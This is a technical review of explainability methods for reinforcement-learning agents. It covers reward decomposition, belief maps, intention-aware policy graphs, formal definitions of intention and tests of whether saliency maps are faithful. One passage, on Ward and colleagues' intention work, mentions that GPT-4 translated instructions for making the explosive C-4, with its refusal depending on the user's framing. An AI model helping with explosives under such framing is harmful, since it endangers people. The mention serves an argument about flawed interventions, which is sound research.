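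Researchers can train such an agent from an existing one. Towers and colleagues used existing Atari agents as teachers for new ones, which took about seven hours of computing per run. In one set of runs, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for their teachers. The explanations describe the new agent and may not hold for its teacher, because two agents with similar scores can depend on different parts of the frame.

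*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the value by both reward type and time, which gives an expected reward of each type at each future step. This could distinguish an item Mario is about to touch from one he might reach much later. But three types over 40 steps make 120 numbers for each action, and nobody would look through 120 saliency maps. One would have to choose the few numbers that differ most between the two actions.

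Other recent work uses a single saliency map. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to steer an aircraft around a no-fly zone. Their maps show only the gradient of the highest total Q-value with respect to six input numbers, though they plan to develop reward decomposition further. The coordinates of the zone's centre dominated the maps as the aircraft passed close to it, which they interpret as increased attention to safety.

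In the described set-up, though, the zone's centre is always at the same point. The network therefore could not learn what a different location would mean, and the gradient measures how its output would respond to a change that never occurred in training. A separate map for the no-fly-zone penalty would have the same flaw. The agent may well avoid the zone by using the aircraft's own position.

If the original agent has to stay unchanged, one can split the reward after training. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward function's code into separate, named parts. Simulating the agent's future and adding up each part then gives a bar for each part without retraining. These bars measure what the agent's behaviour leads to. The agent's network never computed them, so it has no separate output for each part from which to draw a saliency map.

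## Can an agent's intended outcome be recovered from its values or its behaviour?

Splitting the reward usually means training a new agent or changing how the old one learns. It would be easier to use an existing agent's learned values, or the way it plays, to work out what it expects to happen. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that this can't be done from values, because two different futures can have the same value.

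### One value, two routes

Their example is a chain of two decisions. In the first state, s₀, action a₀ leads to state s₁ and action a₁ leads to state s₂, and neither earns a reward. The second action ends the episode with one of these rewards:

| State | Reward for a₀ | Reward for a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 2 | 1 |
| s₂ | 1 | 2 |

Without discounting, the agent can earn 2 by choosing a₀ twice or a₁ twice, so both actions have a value of 2 in s₀, and v(s₀) is also 2. Someone who knows only these values can't tell which route the agent will take.

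Yau and colleagues extend this to a theorem about every environment with more than one optimal policy, and conclude that no post-hoc method could explain an agent's intended outcomes. The proof supports a narrower claim, because it considers only a single value in a single state. Someone with the whole table of Q-values and the rules of the chain could infer much more about the intended outcome. In s₁, the table gives 2 for a₀ and 1 for a₁, so an agent that starts with a₀ will choose a₀ again. The table leaves open only which action the agent will take in s₀, where the values are tied, and observing the agent's first action resolves that.

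Even the whole table doesn't show where its values came from. A value of 2 might reflect a guaranteed reward of 2 or an even chance of 0 and 4. If the agent learned from unrepresentative games, the value might not match what the rules imply. Simulating the trained agent shows where it goes, but not which expected outcomes went into its values.

The theorem also does not cover the inside of a network. Two networks can both output 2 while their hidden layers differ, and those layers might contain information about the route. Researchers look for such information when they probe agents for internal plans. Interventions also provide evidence. If an agent always goes through s₁ but switches to s₂ when someone blocks that route, its choice depended on whether the first route was open.

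This ambiguity limits labels computed from changes in value. In the chain, v(s₀), v(s₁) and v(s₂) are all 2 and the first step earns nothing, so A2CR's gain is 0 whichever way the agent goes. Likewise, if a jump to the mushroom and a jump to the ground beyond the enemy earn the same reward and lead to equally valuable states, the gain can't distinguish them, and any difference between their labels would have to come from the change on the screen.

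### Recording the expected states during training

Yau and colleagues propose solving this by recording the expected states while the agent learns. Alongside each Q(s,a), the program keeps a belief map H(s,a) with an entry for every state-action pair in the environment. Each entry is the expected number of times the agent will visit that pair after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted.

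Q-learning, a standard way to learn such values, moves Q(s,a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γQ(s′,a⁺), where a⁺ is the best action in the next state. The belief map gets the same update, except that the reward is replaced by 1ₛₐ, a map with a 1 at the current pair and 0 everywhere else:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1ₛₐ + γH(s′,a⁺) − H(s,a)]

Suppose that the agent in the chain chooses a₀ twice in every episode, that α is 0.5, and that all the tables start at zero. The belief map for choosing a₀ in s₀ then develops like this:

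| After | Entry for (s₀,a₀) | Entry for (s₁,a₀) | Q(s₀,a₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Episode 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Episode 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Many episodes | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rewards for these two pairs are 0 and 2, and in every row the entries multiplied by the rewards add up to the Q-value. Yau and colleagues call a belief map consistent if this holds for every state and action:

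H(s,a)·R = Q(s,a)

R is the map of rewards, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

The proof is by induction. If the condition holds for all pairs before an update, then afterwards

H_new·R = (1 − α)H(s,a)·R + α[1ₛₐ·R + γH(s′,a⁺)·R]

= (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a⁺)]

The last line is the updated Q-value, so the condition still holds after the update. Since it also holds at the start, when every table is zero, it holds throughout training.

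If the Q-values start at 5 and the belief maps at zero, the first step of the proof fails, although Yau and colleagues expect the maps to become accurate eventually. Deep networks start with random weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The induction step would fail too, because adjusting a network's output for one state-action pair also changes its outputs for others.

Consistency alone doesn't show that a belief map is correct. In the chain, a map for a₀ that placed its second visit at (s₂,a₁) instead of (s₁,a₀) would also give 2, although a₀ never leads to s₂. Yau and colleagues check consistency numerically to verify their code, but because of this value ambiguity, the check can't detect a wrong route with the right total. The better reason to trust a belief map in the tabular case is that it has gone through the same updates as the Q-values.

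The agent also chooses its actions without using H, so deleting the map would not change its play. The map gives an exact breakdown of a number that the agent does use, which makes it closer to the decision than a label from a separate network. However, it records what the agent has learned to expect rather than a plan that the agent consults.

### Blackjack, a cart and a taxi

In Blackjack, a player draws cards to get close to 21 and loses if the total exceeds 21. In one example, the agent holds 10 and the dealer shows a 7. The belief map for drawing a card has one peak at the current hand, because every possible future starts there, and another at 20, because so many cards are worth 10. The agent evidently expects to keep drawing until its total is high enough.

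Comparing a well-trained agent with one that learned from a small, fixed set of recorded experience is more informative. With a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, the second agent's belief map exaggerates the risk of going bust after a hit. (No single card can take a hand of 7 above 21, so the risk must come from later cards.) According to Yau and colleagues, this is why the agent tends to stick, or refuse further cards, too early. Watching it play would show that it sticks too early, but not that it overestimates the risk. One could test this explanation by adding games with a realistic share of busts to the recorded experience, retraining the agent, and checking whether it hits more often.

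In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the belief map and the simulation disagree for a different reason. The physics is deterministic, so the simulation gives the same path each time. But the agent's table divides positions, speeds and angles into coarse bins, so many slightly different situations count as one state. The belief map therefore spreads over more states than the cart visits. Yau and colleagues suggest this reflects the agent's greater uncertainty.

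In Taxi, the agent drives through a small grid to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. Early in a trip, the belief map covers several routes, and it narrows to the shortest one as the taxi approaches its goal. Yau and colleagues subtracted the map for the second-best action from the map for the best. In one state, this revealed two different but equally good routes, a case of value ambiguity. In another, the map for the second-best action showed the taxi stuck where it was.

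Yau and colleagues also trained networks to predict belief maps for Cartpole and Taxi. The Taxi comparisons were similar to those from the tables, but blurrier. They accept that a network's map could show the wrong intention for an agent, and warn that someone might then make a harmful correction or wrongly assign blame for an accident.

The other obstacle is the size of the belief maps. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, which make 3,000 state-action pairs, so a full set of maps has 3,000 × 3,000 = 9 million entries. No such table could list every possible frame of Super Mario Bros. Yau and colleagues suggest instead predicting a few concepts that people understand, such as a pinned piece in chess. For Mario, these might include "has the mushroom" and "is past the enemy". The explanation would then depend on which concepts someone had chosen.

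### Inferring intentions from play

If nobody recorded a belief map during training, one can still watch the finished agent. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) use only records of an agent's states and actions, not its network or reward. They describe each state by a few facts, such as "holding an onion" or "the pot is empty", and count how often each action and next state follow it. From these counts they build a graph with a probability P(s′,a|s) on each connection.

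Someone then proposes desires for the agent. A desire d consists of a set of states, S_d, and an action, a_d, that would fulfil the desire in those states. The main test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver soup. For the desire to deliver soup, S_d contains all states in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving area, and a_d is "interact".

The intention I_d(s) is the probability that the agent, starting from s, will reach a state in S_d and perform a_d. To calculate it, the program works backwards from the states in S_d, adding up the probabilities of the paths that lead there and dropping contributions that become negligible.

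Take an invented graph for Mario. In state A, he approaches the mushroom. With probability 0.8 he runs right into state B, directly below it, and otherwise he turns back for good. In B he jumps with probability 0.7 and otherwise runs past. If the desire is "jump in B", the intentions are

I_d(B) = 0.7 and I_d(A) = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

A person also sets a commitment threshold C and attributes an intention to the agent only in states where I_d(s) is at least C. With C = 0.5, the agent counts as intending to collect the mushroom in both states, but with C = 0.6, it counts as intending to only in B.

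The graph can then answer three kinds of question:

- What does the agent intend to do? The answer lists every desire whose intention reaches the threshold.
- How will it do it? The program follows the connections to the states with the highest intention until the desire is fulfilled. It can also sample many paths and sort them into successes and failures.
- Why this action? The program calculates how much the action is expected to increase the intention. For running right in A, the increase is 0.7 − 0.56 = 0.14.

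Outside S_d, the expected increases used in the "why" answer sum to zero when weighted by the action probabilities, just as advantages do, because I_d(s) is already an average over the actions the agent usually takes. If an agent always took the same action in such a state, the expected increase for that action would be zero, however essential it was. In one Overcooked example, an agent with a dish stands at a pot of finished soup, and the intention to deliver is 0.82. The agent must pick up the soup to deliver it, but the expected increase for doing so is only 0.01, because the agent was almost certain to do it.

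The mushroom's score of 0.7 means that Mario will probably collect it, not that he jumps because of it. If an enemy is always below the mushroom, the desire to jump over the enemy has the same score. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs can't properly be used to work out what the agent would have done in different circumstances, because this requires a causal model.

### How reliable is an attributed intention?

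Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure interpretability and reliability. Interpretability is the share of time the agent has at least one attributed intention. Reliability is the probability that an attributed intention will be fulfilled, calculated as the average of I_d(s) over the states where it exceeds the threshold. In one kitchen, with C = 0.5, an agent had an attributed intention 77 per cent of the time, and the probability of fulfilment was 91 per cent.

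Since the average includes only states above the threshold, a threshold of 0.5 guarantees a reliability above 50 per cent. The reliability is also calculated from the same graph as the intentions. If a sequence of states occurred only once in the recordings and ended with a delivery, every state in it gets an intention of 1. Counting fulfilled intentions in new episodes would be a stricter test.

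An agent that acted at random also scored high on reliability, because the score counted only the few states in which random actions were likely to fulfil a desire eventually. In one kitchen, the agent spent less than 0.1 per cent of its time in those states, so the problem showed up in the interpretability score but would have been missed using reliability alone.

A separate test used the graph to play the game, choosing actions with the recorded probabilities. In the kitchen just mentioned, where one agent scored about 251, the graph scored about 61 points less with the simplest description of the states, but only 7 less with the most detailed one. In a kitchen where the cooks worked in separate areas, the agent scored 108. The graph scored zero with the simplest description, but matched the agent with descriptions that included the partner's position. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note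 with some surprise that the intention measures for that agent barely differed between the descriptions. A graph can therefore score well on intentions while leaving out information that the agent needs to play.

The choice of desires matters as much as the choice of facts. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 short recordings of a car in city traffic. The map data didn't include the colour of traffic lights, so they assumed that every light was red. A car that correctly drove through a green light would then seem to have little intention to stop at lights. They also defined unsafe desires, such as ignoring pedestrians. A car fulfils that desire if it is moving at medium or high speed with a pedestrian on the road ahead and does anything but brake, even if its driver or program has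 noticed the pedestrian and has plenty of room.

A low intention value is ambiguous too. In one Overcooked run, no intention was attributed to an agent for about 80 steps. Both pots were full, and the agent couldn't deliver anything because its partner kept passing onions instead of a plate. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, notes that I_d(s) mixes how strongly the agent favours an outcome with how easily it can achieve it. She proposes comparing I_d(s) with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach by choosing every action to fulfil that desire.

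If Mario can always get from A to B in the graph by running right, the potential intention in A is 1, and the actual intention is only 0.56 because of the agent's choices. If a wall blocked the way, both numbers would be zero, so the actual intention wouldn't show a lack of interest in reaching B. This comparison is still work in progress, as is Montese's plan to handle several intentions at once, such as a car's intentions to change lanes and to stay safe. Comparing the two numbers also wouldn't show whether the agent jumped to get the mushroom or to deal with the enemy below it, since a jump does both.

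### Would the agent still jump if it got the mushroom anyway?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of intention that does address this problem. In its simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome with an action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction was a side effect.

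The reward components from the earlier bar chart make the calculation easy. Jumping was worth 4.7 in total and running 3.5. Jumping scored 3.0 higher than running on the death component and 0.2 higher on the items component.

| Guaranteed if Mario runs | Value of running | Value of jumping | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mushroom | 3.5 + 0.2 = 3.7 | 4.7 | No |
| The same risk of death as after a jump | 3.5 + 3.0 = 6.5 | 4.7 | Yes |

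The definition therefore agrees with the bars that the agent jumped to avoid the enemy. The result can change when a choice is close. If the advantage for death were only 1.9, jumping would beat running by 0.1. Guaranteeing the mushroom would then be enough to make running better, so the mushroom would count as intended.

Ward and colleagues refine the definition for agents with several reasons. If π is the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative, they look for a set of outcomes Y such that

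expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ when Y is fixed as π would have caused it

To exclude side effects, the definition requires that no smaller set satisfy the condition. It includes means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. An agent can't intend an outcome it doesn't believe it can influence.

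This version requires knowing the agent's utilities and beliefs. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, in which one fixes an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent picks the best policy after every possible intervention (robust optimality) and changes its policy only when doing so gives strictly higher utility.

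Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to published experiments with CoinRun, a platform game. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, didn't head for the end, so it did intend to get the coin. A policy graph built only from the original levels could assign both agents a high intention to collect the coin, since both usually reached it there.

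A trained network is rarely robustly optimal, and an intervention may change more than the intended outcome. Ward and colleagues give an example in which the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make C-4. But the added sentence may also have made the text's subject clear, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Editing a Mario frame could mislead in the same way.

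### Any goal fits any behaviour

The assumption of optimality does more work than it may seem to. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner produces the policy whatever the reward is.

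Mario's jump towards the mushroom is therefore compatible with very different explanations:

- The agent gets a reward for mushrooms and plans well.
- It gets a penalty for mushrooms and plans as badly as possible.
- It gets a reward of 1 for pressing exactly the buttons that it presses, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- It has no reward at all, and its planner always produces this behaviour.

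More observation doesn't help, because all four can make the same predictions in every situation. One might hope to choose the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The last two explanations add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour itself, so they are among the simplest possible. The second takes hardly more code than the first, since it only reverses two signs. (The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language that makes any chosen explanation short.)

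Armstrong and Mindermann write about inferring what humans want, where nobody can look up the true reward. For a reinforcement-learning agent, researchers usually know the training reward and the learning algorithm, which rules out many strange combinations. Knowing these still doesn't settle what a particular agent learned to pursue. The first CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins, but it went to the end of the level.

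Interventions don't remove the need for an assumption about rationality either. If the mushroom is guaranteed, an agent that plans well to get mushrooms and one that plans badly to avoid them may change their behaviour in the same way. The test can show that the mushroom affects the agent's behaviour, but calling it a goal assumes that the agent's actions serve its values. A2CR makes this assumption explicitly by treating every action as rational. Anyone who reads a high probability in a policy graph as an intention makes it too. A car that often fails to brake for pedestrians gets a high score for "ignore pedestrians" whether its program gives them no weight or is designed to stop for them but does so badly.

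## Do saliency maps show what the agent's action depends on?

Calling something an agent's goal assumes that the agent acts rationally. A saliency map needs no such assumption because it only marks the parts of the input that should matter to an output. It ought to be easier to check, but researchers have rarely tried. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, by Atrey, Clary and Jensen, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps, in 11 of the papers. Those papers interpreted bright areas as the agent's focus in all 46 claims, and went on to explain its behaviour in 40. Only three claims had any further experimental support.

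Two of those three came from Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to a route it knew from training. The agent left the pellet and carried on as before. In the third case, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface for oxygen. They watched several more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

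### Claims that can fail

Some other claims would be hard to test as stated. One paper says that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues can't see what observation would refute this. Replacing the diver with an enemy could test part of the claim. If the agent confuses the two, its action probabilities should hardly change.

Atrey and colleagues propose writing every claim in the same form:

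{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, which results in {a behaviour}

Researchers then change the game itself and check whether the map changes as the claim predicts. Moving an object within the game produces a frame that the game could generate, whereas blurring pixels changes only the picture and may give the agent a frame that the game could never produce. It is hard to change only what the claim is about, since moving the player, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy.

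Their experiments used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which every object's position can be edited. The agents were advantage actor-critics, the same type that A2CR explains. For each altered game, they drew Jacobian maps, perturbation maps and object maps, which cover one whole object at a time.

### A tunnel, a score and five enemies

The first claim is that an agent playing the game Breakout (unrelated to the A2CR label of the same name) had learned to aim at tunnels. Good players dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. In one frame, the saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which seems to support the claim.

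If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became brighter when it moved right and fainter when it moved left. They also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and the brightness still depended on where the tunnel was.

This is evidence against the agent having a general skill of aiming at tunnels, but the original map may still have been faithful. A network can respond to a gap in one place and ignore one elsewhere, for instance if gaps usually opened in the same place during training. The experiment also measured only salience, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might have aimed at the moved tunnels anyway.

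The second claim is about Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright as the player on the saliency maps, so the agent may have been using the score to keep track of where it was in a familiar game. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and compared the first 1,000 steps with normal play. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the score's salience on the object maps.

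| Displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Resets to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Changes to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Stays fixed | 0.041 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 |

The agent earned less when the score was altered, typically because it died early, but the salience of the score stayed close to its normal pattern. The paper calls all but one of the correlations between reward and salience insignificant, although its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. All four are weak, and the largest accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation.

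In the experiment, changing the score changed the agent's play, so the agent did depend on the score, and the saliency map correctly highlighted it. But the map couldn't show how the agent used the score, or how badly it would play with a wrong one.

For gradient maps, it is unsurprising that behaviour changed while salience didn't. Suppose an output equals 0.02 times the displayed score. Changing the score from 100 to 0 lowers the output by 2, but the gradient is 0.02 in both cases, so a faithful gradient map would look the same before and after.

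The third claim is that Amidar's enemies are brighter on the saliency map when they are close to the player, because the agent has learned to watch out for them. With object saliency maps, the correlations between enemies' distance and salience over 1,000 frames had no consistent sign. When Atrey and colleagues moved salient enemies closer or further away, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

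In the perturbation maps from normal play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were close, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. The paper treats this as a lack of correlation too, but the pattern is consistent and very unlikely to be chance. When the researchers moved the enemies, the pattern largely disappeared, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.13. Something other than distance, perhaps the part of the board where close encounters tend to happen, must have produced most of the original pattern, so watching only normal play would have led someone to believe the claim.

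Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory, meaning that a map can suggest what to test but can't replace the test. Their experiments cover only two games and one type of agent, and the researchers chose claims about unusual, interesting or popular behaviour. The results therefore show that maps can mislead a careful viewer, but not how often this happens. The experiments also mostly test the step from a bright patch to a human concept such as "aiming", not whether the patch itself reflects the network.

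### Scrambling the network

A saliency map that explains a trained network should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the weights in steps, from the output layer back towards the image, and drew a new map after each step.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was scrambled. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map for a fully scrambled network as for the trained one. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. Adebayo and colleagues point out that such maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained network. Crowd workers in Selvaraju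 and colleagues' study found Guided Grad-CAM, the sharpened version, easier to read, even though it was less faithful to the network.

Visual inspection is a poor way to judge these maps. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, so a bird's outline stayed visible in their maps after several of the network's layers had been scrambled. The signs of the values were by then unrelated to the original ones, but a viewer who looks only at brightness would miss that. Grad-CAM's result also depends on the similarity measure. By a common measure of structural similarity, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

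In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network can't have learned what distinguishes a 0 from a 7, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on correct labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

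*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient. A method may also fail them partly because of the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images with several objects and trained one network to name a shape and another to name a digit. On these images, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a map should depend on the network it explains.

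Grad-CAM passes the test but can still highlight places that the network didn't use. Draelos and Carin measured how far its maps were from the locations that raised the score, for 20 kinds of object and two networks. The average distances ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. HiResCAM's distance is guaranteed to be zero, so these numbers measure how much the two methods disagree.

The disagreement can be serious. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM showed that it had used the lungs.

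### A map for one action

The perturbation score that Greydanus and colleagues introduced adds up changes over all actions, so it can't show why the agent chose one of them. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, propose a replacement called SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax,

P(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

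and measures how much the chosen action's share falls when someone perturbs a feature, which gives an altered state s̃:

Δp = P(s,a) − P(s̃,a)

A second term lowers the score if the perturbation also changes the balance among the other actions. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the other actions' shares after and before the perturbation, which is zero if their balance stays the same. Then

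K = 1/(1 + D) and S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

The last formula is the harmonic mean, which is low if either K or Δp is low.

In the earlier example, jumping was worth 4.7 and running right 3.5. Suppose there is a third action, waiting, worth 2.5. Suppose also that covering a cloud lowers all three values by 1, and that covering the enemy removes the risk of death from jumping and running.

| Covered | Jump | Run right | Wait | Fall in jump's Q-value | Δp | K | SARFA |
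|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.5 | | | | |
| Cloud | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enemy | 5.2 | 7.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

An older method uses only the fall in the chosen action's Q-value, so it would highlight the cloud, which has no effect on the choice, and miss the enemy, which decides it. SARFA gets both right, but its second term is harder to justify. The enemy is a reason to jump because it makes running dangerous, yet SARFA lowers the enemy's score for changing the value of running. Without that term, the enemy's score would be 0.72.

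Puri and colleagues tested SARFA mainly on chess, where perturbing a feature means taking a piece off the board. This usually leaves a sensible position, unlike a blur on a screen. Forty players tried to solve puzzles with different maps of the moves of Stockfish, a chess program:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 s |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 41% | 71 s |
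| Fall in the Q-value | 25% | 102 s |

The two older maps lowered the players' accuracy. The paper describes the last one as marginally better than no map, but its own figures show it was worse. In a second test, three experts marked the pieces that mattered in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices best.

Both tests favour maps that highlight what a good human player would consider. Such maps are useful for a chess lesson, but neither test measures faithfulness, as Huber and colleagues point out about the expert markings.

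### Inserting and deleting pixels

Huber and colleagues therefore compared SARFA with four other perturbation methods without using human participants. They used deep Q-networks, which choose actions by their Q-values, trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They took 1,000 states from each game.

The researchers first scrambled the agents' weights and found that the method from Greydanus and colleagues depended less on the output layer than Occlusion Sensitivity did, a very similar method that covers patches of the frame instead of blurring them. To find the cause, they tried two changes. One painted the method's circles black instead of blurring them, and the other based each pixel's importance on the chosen action.

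Summing over all the actions could cause this. Let d be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and W the output weights. The brightness is then ½‖Wd‖². If W has one row for each of n actions, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the expected brightness is ½nσ²‖d‖². This depends only on the size of d, not its direction, so scrambling the output layer should leave the pattern of the map roughly intact. Such a map may therefore show which blurs change the hidden layer as much as it shows which blurs affect the agent's choice.

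The second test, insertion, starts with a fully covered frame. It uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the state, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the agent's support for its original action should return quickly. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

In an invented example, the probability of jumping with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the frame visible might be:

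| Map | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Poor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Deletion instead covers the brightest pixels first, and a smaller area under the curve is better. Huber and colleagues left it out because perturbation maps are also made by covering parts of the frame, so the test would resemble the method too closely.

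Because their agents output Q-values instead of probabilities, they measured insertion twice, once with the chosen action's Q-value and once with its advantage. The methods performed quite differently on the two measures. A map can therefore be good at showing why a situation is valuable but worse at showing why the agent chose its action.

Both tests show the agent frames unlike any it met in training, such as a black screen with a few dozen visible pixels. The agent's output for an action might rise because those pixels matter, or because the network happens to favour that action when most of the screen is black. To reduce this problem, Huber and colleagues used both black and random pixels as cover, citing earlier work that found the choice of cover has a large effect. They also tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose each method's settings by its insertion score on ten states,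 so the benchmark compares methods already tuned to its own test.

### Training a network to draw the map

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VisionMask, which learns to produce maps that do well on this kind of test. A network separate from the agent receives the frame and outputs one mask for each action. VisionMask keeps the highlighted pixels, replaces the rest with a background value, and runs the unchanged agent on the result.

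Training rewards masks that lead the agent to its original action and penalizes masks for other actions if they also lead to it. Given only the pixels outside a mask, the agent should have no preference among actions. A further term limits the mask's size, because a mask that kept the whole frame would easily meet these aims.

One of the six test environments was Super Mario Bros., where the agent was trained by a different method from A2CR's. All scores are percentages, and "same action" is how often the agent chose its original action when shown the masked frame. RISE is a method that repeatedly covers random parts of the frame.

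| Method | Same action | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 20.4 | 67.6 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 18.9 | 38.0 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 55.6 | 21.4 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 16.9 | 56.4 | 20.2 |

VisionMask had the best scores on all three measures in every environment, except that RISE had a better deletion score in Mario. The "same action" comparison is unfair because VisionMask is trained to keep the action the same, while the last two methods produce maps that weren't designed as masks. Insertion and deletion are fairer because they use only the order of the pixels, but their scores still depend on what covers the hidden pixels. When Zuo and colleagues replaced the background value with black, insertion fell from 67.5 to 51.7, while deletion improved from 20.4 to 16.8. The drop in insertion is nearly as large as VisionMask's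 lead over the next best method in the game, which scored 49.0.

A good mask shows that the highlighted pixels are enough to produce the action, but it doesn't show what produced the action in the full frame. If either an enemy or a mushroom would be enough to make Mario jump, the limit on mask size favours a mask with just one of them, which makes the other look irrelevant.

Zuo and colleagues also removed highlighted objects from a few frames. In one frame, the agent moved Mario left near a Piranha Plant, but with the plant removed it chose to jump right. This is direct evidence that the plant affected that action, and it doesn't depend on the saliency map.

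### Following salience through training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues, in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to Atrey and colleagues' objection by measuring salience over many frames and linking it to behaviour. They add up the salience of all the pixels in an object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average the result over a fixed set of 50 inputs. They repeat this during training to see how each object's share of the salience changes. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the shares must come from the network's weights, not from an edge or a bright colour in the picture.

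Ten agents were trained with each of four algorithms. In the game Breakout, all the agents' salience first shifted from the bricks and the score towards the ball and paddle, before their play noticeably improved. But DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values from stored past experience, ended with about 60 per cent of their salience on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for the actor-critic methods, A2C and PPO.

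If these shares reflect what the agents depend on, changing the bricks' colour should hurt the first two agents more, and it did. Their rewards fell by up to nearly 100 per cent, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

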